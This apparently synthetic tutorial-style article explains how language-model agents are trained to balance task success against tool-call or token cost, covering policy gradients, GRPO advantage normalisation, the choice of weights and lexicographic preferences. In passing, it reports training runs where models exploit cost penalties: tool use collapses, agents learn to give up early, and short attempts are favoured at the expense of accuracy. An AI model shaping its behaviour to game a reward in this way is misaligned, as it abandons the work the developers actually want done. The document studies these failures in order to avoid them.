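# Learning a trade-off between success and cost from preference pairs instead of a scalar reward

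## Success, cost and how a policy is trained on rewards

A language model working as an agent writes text, calls tools such as a web search or a Python interpreter, and reads the results, repeating this until it gives an answer. Its developers usually want it to complete the task at low cost, whether they measure cost in tokens, tool calls, database queries or side effects. These goals can conflict, because one more search sometimes finds a missing fact and sometimes only adds cost. Developers therefore have to specify in training how much cost a gain in success is worth. They usually score each attempt with a single number, often success minus a weight times cost, and use reinforcement learning to train the model to increase it. Alternatively, they can specify only which of two attempts is better and train on many such pairs, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Whether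 pairs add anything depends on what training on the single number can already do, which is more than it first appears.

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark of long questions that call for several tools, and had a language model judge every tool call in 221 attempts. The judge marked 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Before any training on cost, the 9-billion-parameter model answered 40.2% of the questions correctly and made 8.26 calls per question. About one attempt in six reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer, so some calls can be cut without lowering the success rate, but further cuts trade success for fewer calls.

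### One task, four runs

Suppose an agent is allowed up to 10 tool calls on a task, and the cost is the number of calls it makes. A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at the task, including everything the model wrote and did. In four runs, the agent succeeds with 2 calls in run A and with 8 in run B, then fails after 1 call in run C and after 6 in run D. Nearly everyone would rank A first and D last. B and C are harder to rank against each other because B succeeded but used eight times as many calls as C.

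The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over runs. Given the task, it assigns every possible run τ a probability π(τ), and that probability depends on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A scalar reward R(τ) is a single number for a run. If only success counts, A and B get 1, and C and D get 0. If each call also costs 0.05, the four rewards become 0.90, 0.60, −0.05 and −0.30. (The 0.05 is only an illustration here; how to choose the weight is a problem of its own.)

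### A gradient that never touches the reward

Policy-gradient methods change θ so that the expected reward J goes up. J is the sum, over all possible runs, of π(τ) R(τ). Write ∇ for the gradient in θ, the list of slopes that shows how a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Then:

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇π(τ)

= Σ π(τ) R(τ) ∇log π(τ)

= the average of R(τ) ∇log π(τ) over runs sampled from the policy.

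The first line holds because R(τ) does not depend on θ. Run A has a right answer and two calls whatever the parameters are; they only change how often A happens. The second line uses the rule that the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. In the last line, the weights π(τ) turn the sum into an average, which a developer can estimate by running the model a few times. Each sampled run contributes its reward times the direction in parameter space that makes that run more probable.

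∇R does not appear in the formula. The only derivative needed is the gradient of the log-probability, which is easy to compute for a language model because the log-probability of a run is a sum over the tokens the model wrote. The tools' replies also affect how probable a run is, but *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) shows that their terms do not contain θ and drop out on differentiation. The search engine and the program that checks the answer can therefore remain black boxes.

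Statisticians call ∇log π the score, so this formula is called the score-function estimator ("score" here does not mean a run's reward). *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, and Ronald Williams developed it for reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. To use it, one must be able to sample runs, differentiate their log-probability and evaluate their reward, but the reward need not be differentiable. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends the estimator when the quantity of interest is discrete or a black box.

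Expected success has a useful slope with respect to θ, even though a single run's pass-or-fail result has none. Expected success is the total probability of all the runs that succeed, and this probability changes smoothly as θ changes.

However, the estimator is noisy. Adding 100 to every reward in the example leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged, but every sampled run, even a failure, then gets a large push towards higher probability. The differences between these pushes show only over very many samples. To reduce the noise, we subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward, and weight each run by R(τ) − b. This does not change the estimate on average, because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof token by token. The difference R(τ) − b is the run's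 advantage, which measures how much better it did than the baseline. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more probable and runs with a negative advantage less probable.

### GRPO and the reference policy

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard for language models, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of G runs on the same task and compares each with the others:

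advantage of run i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the four runs this gives the following.

| Run | Success | Cost | Reward, success only | Advantage | Reward, 0.05 per call | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.90 | +1.27 |
| B | yes | 8 | 1 | +1 | 0.60 | +0.65 |
| C | no | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.70 |
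| D | no | 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | −1.22 |

When only success counts, training reinforces A and B equally, and nothing discourages B's six extra calls. When the reward also penalizes calls, A is reinforced about twice as strongly as B, and D is discouraged more than C. The exact figures deserve little weight, partly because they depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by G, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, gives A an advantage of 1.27, while dividing by G − 1 gives 1.10. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and reward diversity among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is. Four runs are also very few; the *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 per question. If all the runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward supplies no gradient for that task.

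GRPO gives every token in a run the advantage of the whole run. Since the runs come from a slightly older copy of the policy, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under that copy. It also clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so moving the probability past the band in the favoured direction doesn't increase the objective any further. Clipping limits single steps, while a separate term limits how far the policy drifts over the whole of training. That term matters more for what follows because the derivation of DPO starts from it.

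The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before this training began. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over runs sampled from the current policy, and β sets how strict the penalty is. At β = 0.1, a run that training has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy adds 0.1 × log 10, about 0.23, to the penalty when it is sampled. At 0.05 per call that equals the price of between four and five tool calls. The purpose is to stop the policy from running off to strange outputs that happen to earn a high reward.

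The *DeepSeekMath* recipe put this penalty directly into the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04. Many later recipes leave it out, so the reference policy is optional in GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that the teams behind the language models OLMo 3 and Magistral dropped the penalty, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on tool use in mathematics, also omits it.

### Three meanings of "non-differentiable"

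The trade-off between success and cost can be called "non-differentiable" in three different senses, and one of them is mistaken as an objection to policy gradients. The term appears in a natural argument for preference pairs, which is that gradient methods cannot handle a non-differentiable trade-off.

**The reward has no gradient in the model's parameters.** This is true of nearly every reward in agent training, since a run makes a whole number of tool calls and a checker returns pass or fail. It rules out the pathwise estimator, which backpropagates through the objective itself. That method writes each sample as a differentiable function of the parameters and some random noise, then applies the chain rule through to the final result. A count of tool calls has zero slope wherever its slope is defined, so the method gets no useful gradient from it. The score-function estimator does not differentiate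 the reward, as the derivation above shows, and neither does GRPO, which is based on it. The missing gradient is therefore no reason to prefer pairs to policy gradients. The choice between pairs and scalar rewards depends on the other two meanings: a utility that jumps or ranks one goal strictly above another, and a goal for the policy as a whole.

**The desired utility has a jump or puts one goal strictly first.** A developer may consider a run acceptable up to five calls and worthless from the sixth, or may follow a success-first rule, where any success beats any failure and cost decides only between runs with the same result. Policy gradients can train on a utility with a jump as readily as on a smooth one, but it is hard to find a number that expresses the developer's preference in the first place. A weighted sum trades success for cost at a fixed rate, and if the penalty per call is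 high enough, it contradicts the success-first rule. With a penalty of 0.2 per call, run B succeeds but scores −0.6, below the −0.2 of run C, which fails after fewer calls.

*Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a utility of this kind: 1 for a correct answer, minus a weight α if the model used a tool. It warns that if α is too high, the model may avoid tools even when it needs them. Something similar has happened with a more elaborate reward than a weighted sum. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier method that rewards efficiency, its tool use fell to 0.01 calls per run after step 300. Tool use did not collapse in the two smaller models trained with the same method.

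Ye and colleagues want every failure to score below every success, and they point out that a penalty added per step does not guarantee this. They still use a scalar reward, but they multiply the value of the result by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of adding a penalty. A success has a value of 1, so it scores at least 0.5 however wasteful it was. A failure can earn partial credit for the evidence it gathered, but they cap that credit below one third, so it scores under 0.5 however few calls it made. A scalar reward can therefore give success strict priority, but it takes some design, because the most obvious choice does not guarantee it.

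An ordinary goal such as "the highest success rate at an average of no more than 4.5 calls" applies to the policy as a whole rather than to any single run. Whether an 8-call success is acceptable depends on what the policy does in its other runs.

Suppose that on some hard task the policy can produce only runs like B, the 8-call success, and C, the 1-call failure. If it produces B with probability p, its success rate is p and it makes 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p calls on average. The budget of 4.5 calls limits p to 0.5, so the best permitted policy produces B and C equally often. Maximizing a reward for single runs cannot single out this mix, whether the reward is a weighted sum or any other function. The expected reward is p × R(B) + (1 − p) × R(C), which is linear in p. If R(B) is higher, the maximum is at p = 1, which exceeds the budget. If R(C) is higher, the maximum is at p = 0, and the policy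 never succeeds. If the two are equal, every p gives the same expected reward. A penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps some probability on both runs, but the mix then depends on β and the starting model, and someone has to search for a reward that brings the average to 4.5 calls.

Reinforcement-learning theory calls such problems constrained Markov decision processes. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, one reward sets the objective while others restrict which policies are allowed. This is in tension with the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to confirm or refute the hypothesis. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*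 (2021) shows that a reward that stays fixed over time cannot express goals that are convex functions of how often the policy visits each state and action, a broad class that includes constrained problems. It instead recasts the problem as a game in which the reward changes as the policy does, much as a developer might raise the penalty for each call whenever the average goes over budget and lower it afterwards.

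Using preference pairs does not solve this problem by itself. A preference is also a judgment about individual runs, and neither run in the pair can show whether the policy meets a limit on the average across runs.

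## Putting success and cost into one number

Write λ for the trade-off weight, so that the weighted sum is

reward = success − λ × cost.

If the cost is the number of tool calls, one success is worth 1/λ calls, or ten calls at λ = 0.1. At that λ, run A (a success with 2 calls) scores 0.8, B (a success with 8) scores 0.2, C (a failure after 1) scores −0.1, and D (a failure after 6) scores −0.6.

The order A, B, C, D holds only for some values of λ. B scores 1 − 8λ and C scores −λ, so B ranks above C only when λ is less than 1/7, or about 0.143. Above that value, C ranks higher even though it failed, because B's seven extra calls subtract more from its score than its success adds. The same calculation for the other pairs gives four possible orders.

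| λ | Order, best first | Successes that rank below a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1/7 | A, B, C, D | none |
| 1/7 to 1/2 | A, C, B, D | B, below C |
| 1/2 to 1 | A, C, D, B | B, below C and D |
| above 1 | C, A, D, B | A, below C; B, below C and D |

At every positive λ, A ranks above B and D, and C ranks above D. In each of these pairs, the higher-ranked run is at least as good on both success and cost and better on at least one, which is called Pareto dominance. The choice of λ affects a pair's order only when the run that succeeded also cost more.

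### Where λ comes from

Calls and tokens often have a price because providers charge for them, but a solved task is much harder to price. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) mention how hard it is to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. One medical study needed a number for a patient's death and used −60.

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, faced the same problem when they used reinforcement learning to compare treatments for schizophrenia. A drug that relieves symptoms better may have worse side effects, and patients differ in which they mind more. They argue that the data alone cannot determine what to optimize, because that depends on what the people making the decision want. So they find the range of weights for which each treatment is best. In a small worked example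 with two measures and four actions, the best action changes when the weight on the second measure passes about 0.43 and again at 0.75. Someone whose weight is near 0.6 doesn't need to know it exactly, but at 0.42 a small increase would change the best action. The table above does the same for the four runs. It doesn't determine which λ to use, but it shows that 0.02 and 0.12 rank the runs identically, while 0.15 ranks them differently.

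*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) is a recent example of choosing a weight. It trains search agents on answer quality plus a weighted bonus for retrieving useful evidence. The arithmetic is the same for a bonus as for a cost. Answer quality (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) and retrieval progress both run from 0 to 1, and the weight on retrieval is 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But a partly correct answer can still outrank a better one if its retrieval progress is higher. For example, an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and full retrieval progress scores 0.85, ahead of an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and no progress.

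The researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs and counted how often each one reversed the order of two runs with different F1 scores. A developer could run the same check on a cost penalty with little compute. The check measures how much a weight changes the ranking by success, but the developer must still judge how much change is acceptable. Even a carefully chosen weight λ may have no effect in some groups of runs, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the weight.

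### Success first, for single runs

A developer who can't price a success may prefer the success-first rule. For single runs, a weighted sum can express it exactly if λ is small enough. Suppose no run can cost more than C_max. The most expensive success then scores 1 − λ × C_max, and the best conceivable failure, which costs nothing, scores 0. Every success therefore beats every failure if λ is below 1/C_max, and any positive λ puts the cheaper run first when the results are equal. With a limit of 10 calls, every λ between 0 and 0.1 gives the success-first order. (The four runs allow anything up to 1/7 because their costs only range from 1 to 8.)

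If there is no limit on cost, no λ is small enough to rank every success above every failure, since a success that costs more than 1/λ scores below a failure that costs nothing. The formula success − cost/(1 + cost) still works because it always subtracts less than 1, so every success scores above 0 and no failure does. *Ordinal measurement* states the general result for countable sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If all the members of such a set can be ranked without cycles, some assignment of numbers reproduces the ranking. Pass-or-fail runs with whole-number costs meet that condition.

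### Success rate first, for policies

No fixed λ can express the natural version of the rule for policies, which is to choose the policy with the highest success rate and use mean cost only to break ties.

Take λ = 0.05, which is well inside the safe range for single runs. Policy P produces A half the time and C half the time, so it succeeds on 50% of its runs and averages 1.5 calls. Policy Q produces B 51% of the time and C otherwise, so it succeeds on 51% and averages 4.57 calls. Q should rank higher because it succeeds more often, but its expected reward is 0.51 − 0.05 × 4.57, or about 0.28, while P's is 0.425. To put Q ahead, λ would have to be below about 0.0033. If Q's success rate were 50.1% instead, λ would have to be below about 0.00033. For any positive λ, a policy that succeeds slightly more often can still get a lower expected reward because it makes more calls. Setting λ to zero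 doesn't help, because the reward then no longer favors fewer calls when two policies succeed equally often.

Nor would a more elaborate reward for single runs work. Let R(A), R(B) and R(C) be any numbers at all. A policy that always produces A must beat one that always produces B, since both always succeed and A is cheaper, so R(A) has to be larger than R(B). Now let Q produce B with probability ½ + ε and C otherwise. Its expected reward minus P's is

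½ (R(B) − R(A)) + ε (R(B) − R(C)).

The first term is negative, and the second goes to zero as ε does, so for a small enough ε, P earns more reward even though Q succeeds more often. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the general version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If policies are ranked by one expected reward, with ties broken by another, no single reward gives the same ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

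The success-rate rule fails continuity, one of Bowling and colleagues' conditions for a scalar reward. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists here. Any chance of C, however small, brings the success rate below 100% and makes the mixture worse than B. With no chance of C, the mixture is just A, which is better than B.

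In the 1950s, the economist Gerard Debreu proved a stronger result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, he showed that no standard utility function can represent a lexicographic order, which gives one good absolute priority over another. So if success has absolute priority over cost, no function of a policy's success rate and mean cost can represent that order, however it combines the two. Suppose such a function existed. For every possible success rate, take two policies with that rate but different mean costs. The function must give the one with the lower mean cost a higher score, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different success rates can't overlap, because every policy at 50.1%, for example, must score above every policy at 50%. Each gap contains at least one fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers. But there are more possible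 success rates than fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for every success rate, and the function can't exist.

Debreu's argument needs a continuum of success rates. For finite sets, Dean (2015) gives the theorem in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that every complete and consistent ranking has a utility function. Suppose a developer is choosing among ten finished models, each tested on 1,000 runs. Any two unequal success rates then differ by at least 0.001, so with a limit of 10 calls, any positive λ below 0.0001 reproduces the rule. During training, however, the success probabilities change continuously, so no positive λ is guaranteed to reproduce it. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives an alternative to a single number, a list of expected utilities compared in order of priority.

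Few developers would probably want this rule for policies if they thought it through, because it would have them triple the number of calls to raise the success rate from 50% to 50.1%. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) attribute the unreasonableness of lexicographic orders mainly to such marginal differences, and they see merit in the orders where differences are never marginal. The difference between passing and failing a single run is never marginal, whereas two success rates can differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

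An obvious repair is to ignore small differences, as the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969. Suppose the policy with fewer calls wins unless the other policy's success rate is more than one percentage point higher. Then a policy with 50.0% success and 2 calls beats one with 50.8% and 4 calls, which beats one with 51.6% and 6 calls. But the third policy beats the first, because its success rate is 1.6 points higher. These preferences form a cycle, so they can't be represented by giving each policy a single number. A fixed exchange rate between success and cost avoids such cycles, so it seems more sensible, provided someone can name the rate.

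### What a linear weight can reach

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates. A developer should want a policy on the front, but a weighted sum may not be able to reach all of it. Suppose there are three policies:

- X succeeds on 30% of its runs with 1 call on average.
- Y succeeds on 50% with 4 calls.
- Z succeeds on 90% with 7 calls.

None of X, Y and Z dominates another. Y gains 0.2 in success over X but makes three more calls, so it beats X only if λ is below 0.067. It makes three fewer calls than Z but loses 0.4 in success, so it beats Z only if λ is above 0.133. No λ satisfies both conditions. On a graph of success against cost, Y lies below the straight line from X to Z, in a concave part of the front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours policies in such regions.

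But the loss of Y doesn't matter if the developer cares only about averages, because they can toss a coin before each run to choose between X and Z. This mixture succeeds on 60% of runs and averages 4 calls, so it dominates Y. Mixing fills every dip in the front with a straight line, and every policy on the new front is among the best for some λ. Mixing is also ordinary for a language model, which is already a probability distribution over runs.

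Even with mixing, λ can't select a particular point on the straight part, for the same reason that no reward for single runs could pick out the half-and-half mix of B and C. At λ = 0.1, X, Z and all their mixtures have the same expected reward. The best policy is Z when λ is slightly below 0.1 and X when it is slightly above.

### The utility of an average and the average of utilities

A mixture can also be worse than Y even when their averages are the same. If Y always makes 4 calls, while the mixture makes 1 or 7 with equal probability, a user who gives up after 5 calls would find half of the mixture's runs useless.

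Consider a policy that produces A and B equally often, so it always succeeds and averages 5 calls. Suppose the developer's rule is that up to 5 calls is fine and anything above is worthless. If the rule applies to each run, because a user is waiting for the answer, then A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and the average utility is 0.5. If it applies to the average, because the developer pays one bill at the end of the month, the policy is within the limit and its utility is 1. A weighted sum gives the same value either way, because the average of 1 − 2λ and 1 − 8λ is 1 − 5λ, which is also the value of the average outcome.

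When the rule applies to each run, a scalar reward can express it easily by giving 1 for a success within five calls and 0 for anything else. A limit on the average, however, conflicts with independence, another of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, which requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed with the same third option. Under the earlier limit of 4.5 calls on average, the developer prefers a policy that always produces C to one that always produces B, because the latter breaks the limit. If half of each policy's runs are replaced with C, the policy that produced only B becomes half B and half C, which meets the limit exactly and succeeds half the time. The developer now prefers this policy, because the other still never succeeds.

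Policy gradients can still optimize a utility of averages if it is smooth. Skalse and Abate suggest differentiating the utility itself. By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of the success rate times the utility's slope with respect to success rate, plus the gradient of the mean cost times the utility's slope with respect to mean cost. Each update is therefore equivalent to training on a weighted sum, with λ equal to the ratio of the two slopes (with the sign reversed, since cost lowers utility). The slopes depend on the current averages, so the developer has to recalculate λ as the policy changes.

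### Is a scalar reward enough for any goal?

These limits are part of a wider dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximize reward. They argue that a simple reward in a rich environment demands many abilities. A squirrel that minimizes hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and cope with the seasons. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and from that it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of conflicting goals as well as risk-averse utilities, and they regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

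Vamplew and colleagues reply that methods for lists of rewards are the general case, since a scalar is a list with only one entry. They also argue that an agent that learns about success and cost separately can adjust almost at once when the price of a call changes, while an agent trained only on the sum has to learn again. They add that separate rewards make it easier to explain a bad decision, and that maximizing one number without limit is dangerous. Their strongest theoretical claim is that a scalar cannot represent a lexicographic order. This is right for success rates but not in general, since a small λ can represent that order for pass-or-fail runs.

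The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities would arise from maximizing a reward, and they explicitly separate this from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express every goal. A kitchen robot might become very capable by maximizing a crude measure of cleanliness and still break more plates than its owner would like. A developer who wants a particular trade-off between success and cost needs to know whether a reward can express it.

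Abel and colleagues prove that some goals cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. This holds whether the goal is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, but may choose any direction. In a smaller example, an agent visits two states and should take a different action in each. If a Markov reward makes both "left, then right" and "right, then left" optimal, each action must be optimal in each state, so "left, then left" is optimal too. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. *On the Expressivity of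 Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

This limit matters little for a language-model agent that gets its reward at the end of a run. The program that scores the run can read the whole transcript, and the model's context usually contains its earlier actions. Bowling and colleagues note that adding such history to the state resolves the problem in the two-action example.

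The same is true of the risk-averse utilities that Silver and colleagues rely on. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot in general express them, for instance a preference for a reliable 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, but think it is of little use because the designer would need to know the environment in detail. This objection seems weak for a finished transcript, since a program can count the calls and apply any curve to the total.

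Access to the full history does not remove the limits on averages. Skalse and Abate's central theorem is that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their expected values for several rewards, then a fixed weighted sum of those rewards can too. So, apart from trivial cases, no single reward can reproduce the ranking given by maximizing success under a limit on mean cost. The theorem applies to ranking all policies. Some Markov reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy optimal. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more relevant because training rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

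A defender of scalar rewards can argue that a goal that violates independence or continuity isn't rational. This is somewhat convincing for the success-rate rule, but less so for a monthly budget, because such budgets are ordinary. The developer could restore independence by treating the whole month as one long run and giving a single reward for its total successes and total bill. However, GRPO compares short runs on the same task, and would need many such months to form one group.

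## What policy-gradient training does with a combined reward

Even if a developer finds the penalty per tool call, λ, that expresses exactly the trade-off they want, GRPO does not apply it unchanged. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel λ entirely.

### When every run succeeds, λ cancels

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, set out the algebra for response length, and tool calls give the same result. If every run in a group succeeds, run i with cost cᵢ earns 1 − λcᵢ. Write c̄ for the group's mean cost and σ for the standard deviation of its costs. The mean reward is then 1 − λc̄, and the standard deviation of the rewards is λσ, so

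advantage of run i = ((1 − λcᵢ) − (1 − λc̄)) / (λσ) = (c̄ − cᵢ) / σ.

In a group of A and B, the mean cost is 5 calls and the standard deviation is 3, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. Their rewards are 0.90 and 0.60 at λ = 0.05, and 0.998 and 0.992 at λ = 0.001, but their advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The advantages shrink only if λ is so small that the tiny constant most programs add to the denominator starts to matter, and they are zero if λ is zero.

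The push is in the right direction, since A did the same job with fewer calls, but its strength is a problem. All tasks share the model's parameters, so the push towards fewer calls on easy tasks competes with the push towards success on hard ones, and the developer chose λ to balance the two. In a group of two, even the size of the saving has no effect, so a success with 3 calls in B's place would also get −1.

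Such groups become more common as the model improves. If it solves a task 90% of the time, all runs succeed in 43% of groups of eight. At 95%, the share rises to 66%.

The same cancellation happens when every run fails. In a group of C and D, C gets +1 for failing after one call and D gets −1, so the agent learns at full strength to give up early. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how this can continue unchecked in models that reason at length. When failed runs differ only in length, GRPO divides by a smaller spread as their lengths converge, so the advantages stay large and training keeps shortening the failures.

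With two runs, λ affects only which run is favored, even if one succeeds and the other fails. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Against C, B gets +1 at every λ below 1/7 and −1 at every λ above it. A developer who trains on groups of two therefore in effect supplies only the judgment that one run is better, the same information as a preference pair.

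### A success with a negative advantage

In larger groups that contain both successes and failures, λ does affect the advantages, and a high value can give a success a negative advantage, so that training discourages it. The mean reward of the four runs is 0.5 − 4.25λ, and B earns 1 − 8λ. The difference between B's reward and the mean is 0.5 − 3.75λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 2/15, or about 0.133. B still ranks above C until λ reaches 1/7, or about 0.143. At λ = 0.2, B has an advantage of −0.38, while C, which failed, has +0.23.

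The λ above which B's advantage turns negative depends on the other runs in the group. If a second copy of A replaces D, this threshold is 1/19, or about 0.053. B's advantage is then negative at a λ of 0.06, even though that λ ranks every success above every failure when runs are limited to 10 calls. If B is instead the only success, alongside D and two copies of C, the threshold rises to 3/16, or about 0.19. So successes that use many calls lose probability mainly on tasks that the model usually solves, while a rare success on a hard task is unlikely to lose probability.

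A negative advantage for B can be correct, because B's reward was below the average and moving probability from B to runs with higher rewards raises the expected reward. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that training then fails to distinguish a long success from a failure, and may suppress exploration that hard problems need. This seems to be an objection to the weighted sum as a goal more than to how GRPO optimizes it.

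### Different results, equal advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what GRPO can lose when it adds up several pass-or-fail rewards. In the paper's example, a run can earn one point on each of two rewards, say for succeeding and for staying within a budget, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. If two runs in a group have equal totals, both advantages are zero. If the totals differ, the better run gets +0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 (with the standard deviation calculated by dividing by G − 1). A success within the budget therefore gets no more credit than a success that broke it when each is compared with a run that earned nothing.

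The proposed fix, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. Total rewards of 1 and 0 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 2 and 0 now give ±1.41.

With equal weights, GDPO gives zero advantages, not the non-zero ones they suggest, in a group of three runs where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each run's normalized scores on the two rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero.

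### What happened when researchers varied the weight

Most of the experiments measure cost in tokens on mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about tool calls. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on about 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 runs per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned a bonus, whether or not the answer was correct. They compared bonuses of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

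Cutting the bonus to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the share of responses over the limit. On AIME, a difficult high-school contest, that share moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. It did not consistently rise when the bonus went from 0.75 to 0.5, and it clearly rose under both methods only at 0.25.

GDPO was about as insensitive to the weight as GRPO, so the cancellation of λ can't be the whole explanation. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to how much easier it is to learn to stop before 4,000 tokens than to solve more problems. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within roughly 100 steps, while the correctness score fell. Correctness later recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Once nearly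 every response is short enough, the length reward hardly varies within a group, so changing its weight has little effect.

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect with a different reward. The method records the shortest correct solution found so far in training for each problem. A correct answer at most 10% longer than that solution earns 1, a longer correct answer earns a reduced reward, and a wrong answer earns 0. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME24 and on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems.

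| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| Model before this training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |

The collapse at 0 makes sense because a long correct answer then earns no more than a wrong one. At 0.3, every success still earns more than every failure, yet accuracy fell about 11 percentage points below the original model's on both benchmarks. Suppose a short attempt at some problem succeeds 40% of the time and a long one always succeeds. The short attempt earns 0.4 on average and the long one 0.3, so training favours the short attempt. As in the earlier comparison of policies P and Q, ranking individual runs by success first didn't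 protect the success rate.

### Paying for low cost only when the run succeeds

The simplest repair is to make the reward

success × (1 − λ × cost),

so that every failure earns 0, however few calls it made. A group in which every run fails then supplies no gradient, and the agent no longer learns to give up early. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, list several earlier length rewards that apply only to correct answers.

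With this reward, λ still has no effect in groups where every run succeeds, since A and B still get +1 and −1. The reward also makes B's advantage negative at a lower λ. Among the four runs, the threshold falls from 2/15 to 1/11, because C and D are no longer penalized for their calls and the mean reward rises. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* likewise finds that when only successful runs are compared on length, training can still collapse in a second way, by shortening them too much, so it also reduces the pressure on length whenever accuracy drops.

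A bonus for a success that uses few resources is safer than a penalty for one that uses many, because a bonus cannot push a success's reward below a failure's. When Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the length bonus only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of responses over 4,000 tokens also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but it had been 85.6% before training. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over 4,000 tokens from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the bonus's weight also began to have the intended effect, as the share of overlong responses rose steadily under both methods when the weight was reduced from 1 to 0.25.

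Li, Lou and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with partial credit. Their method, GR3, multiplies the task reward by

1 / (1 + α × cost / mean cost of the group),

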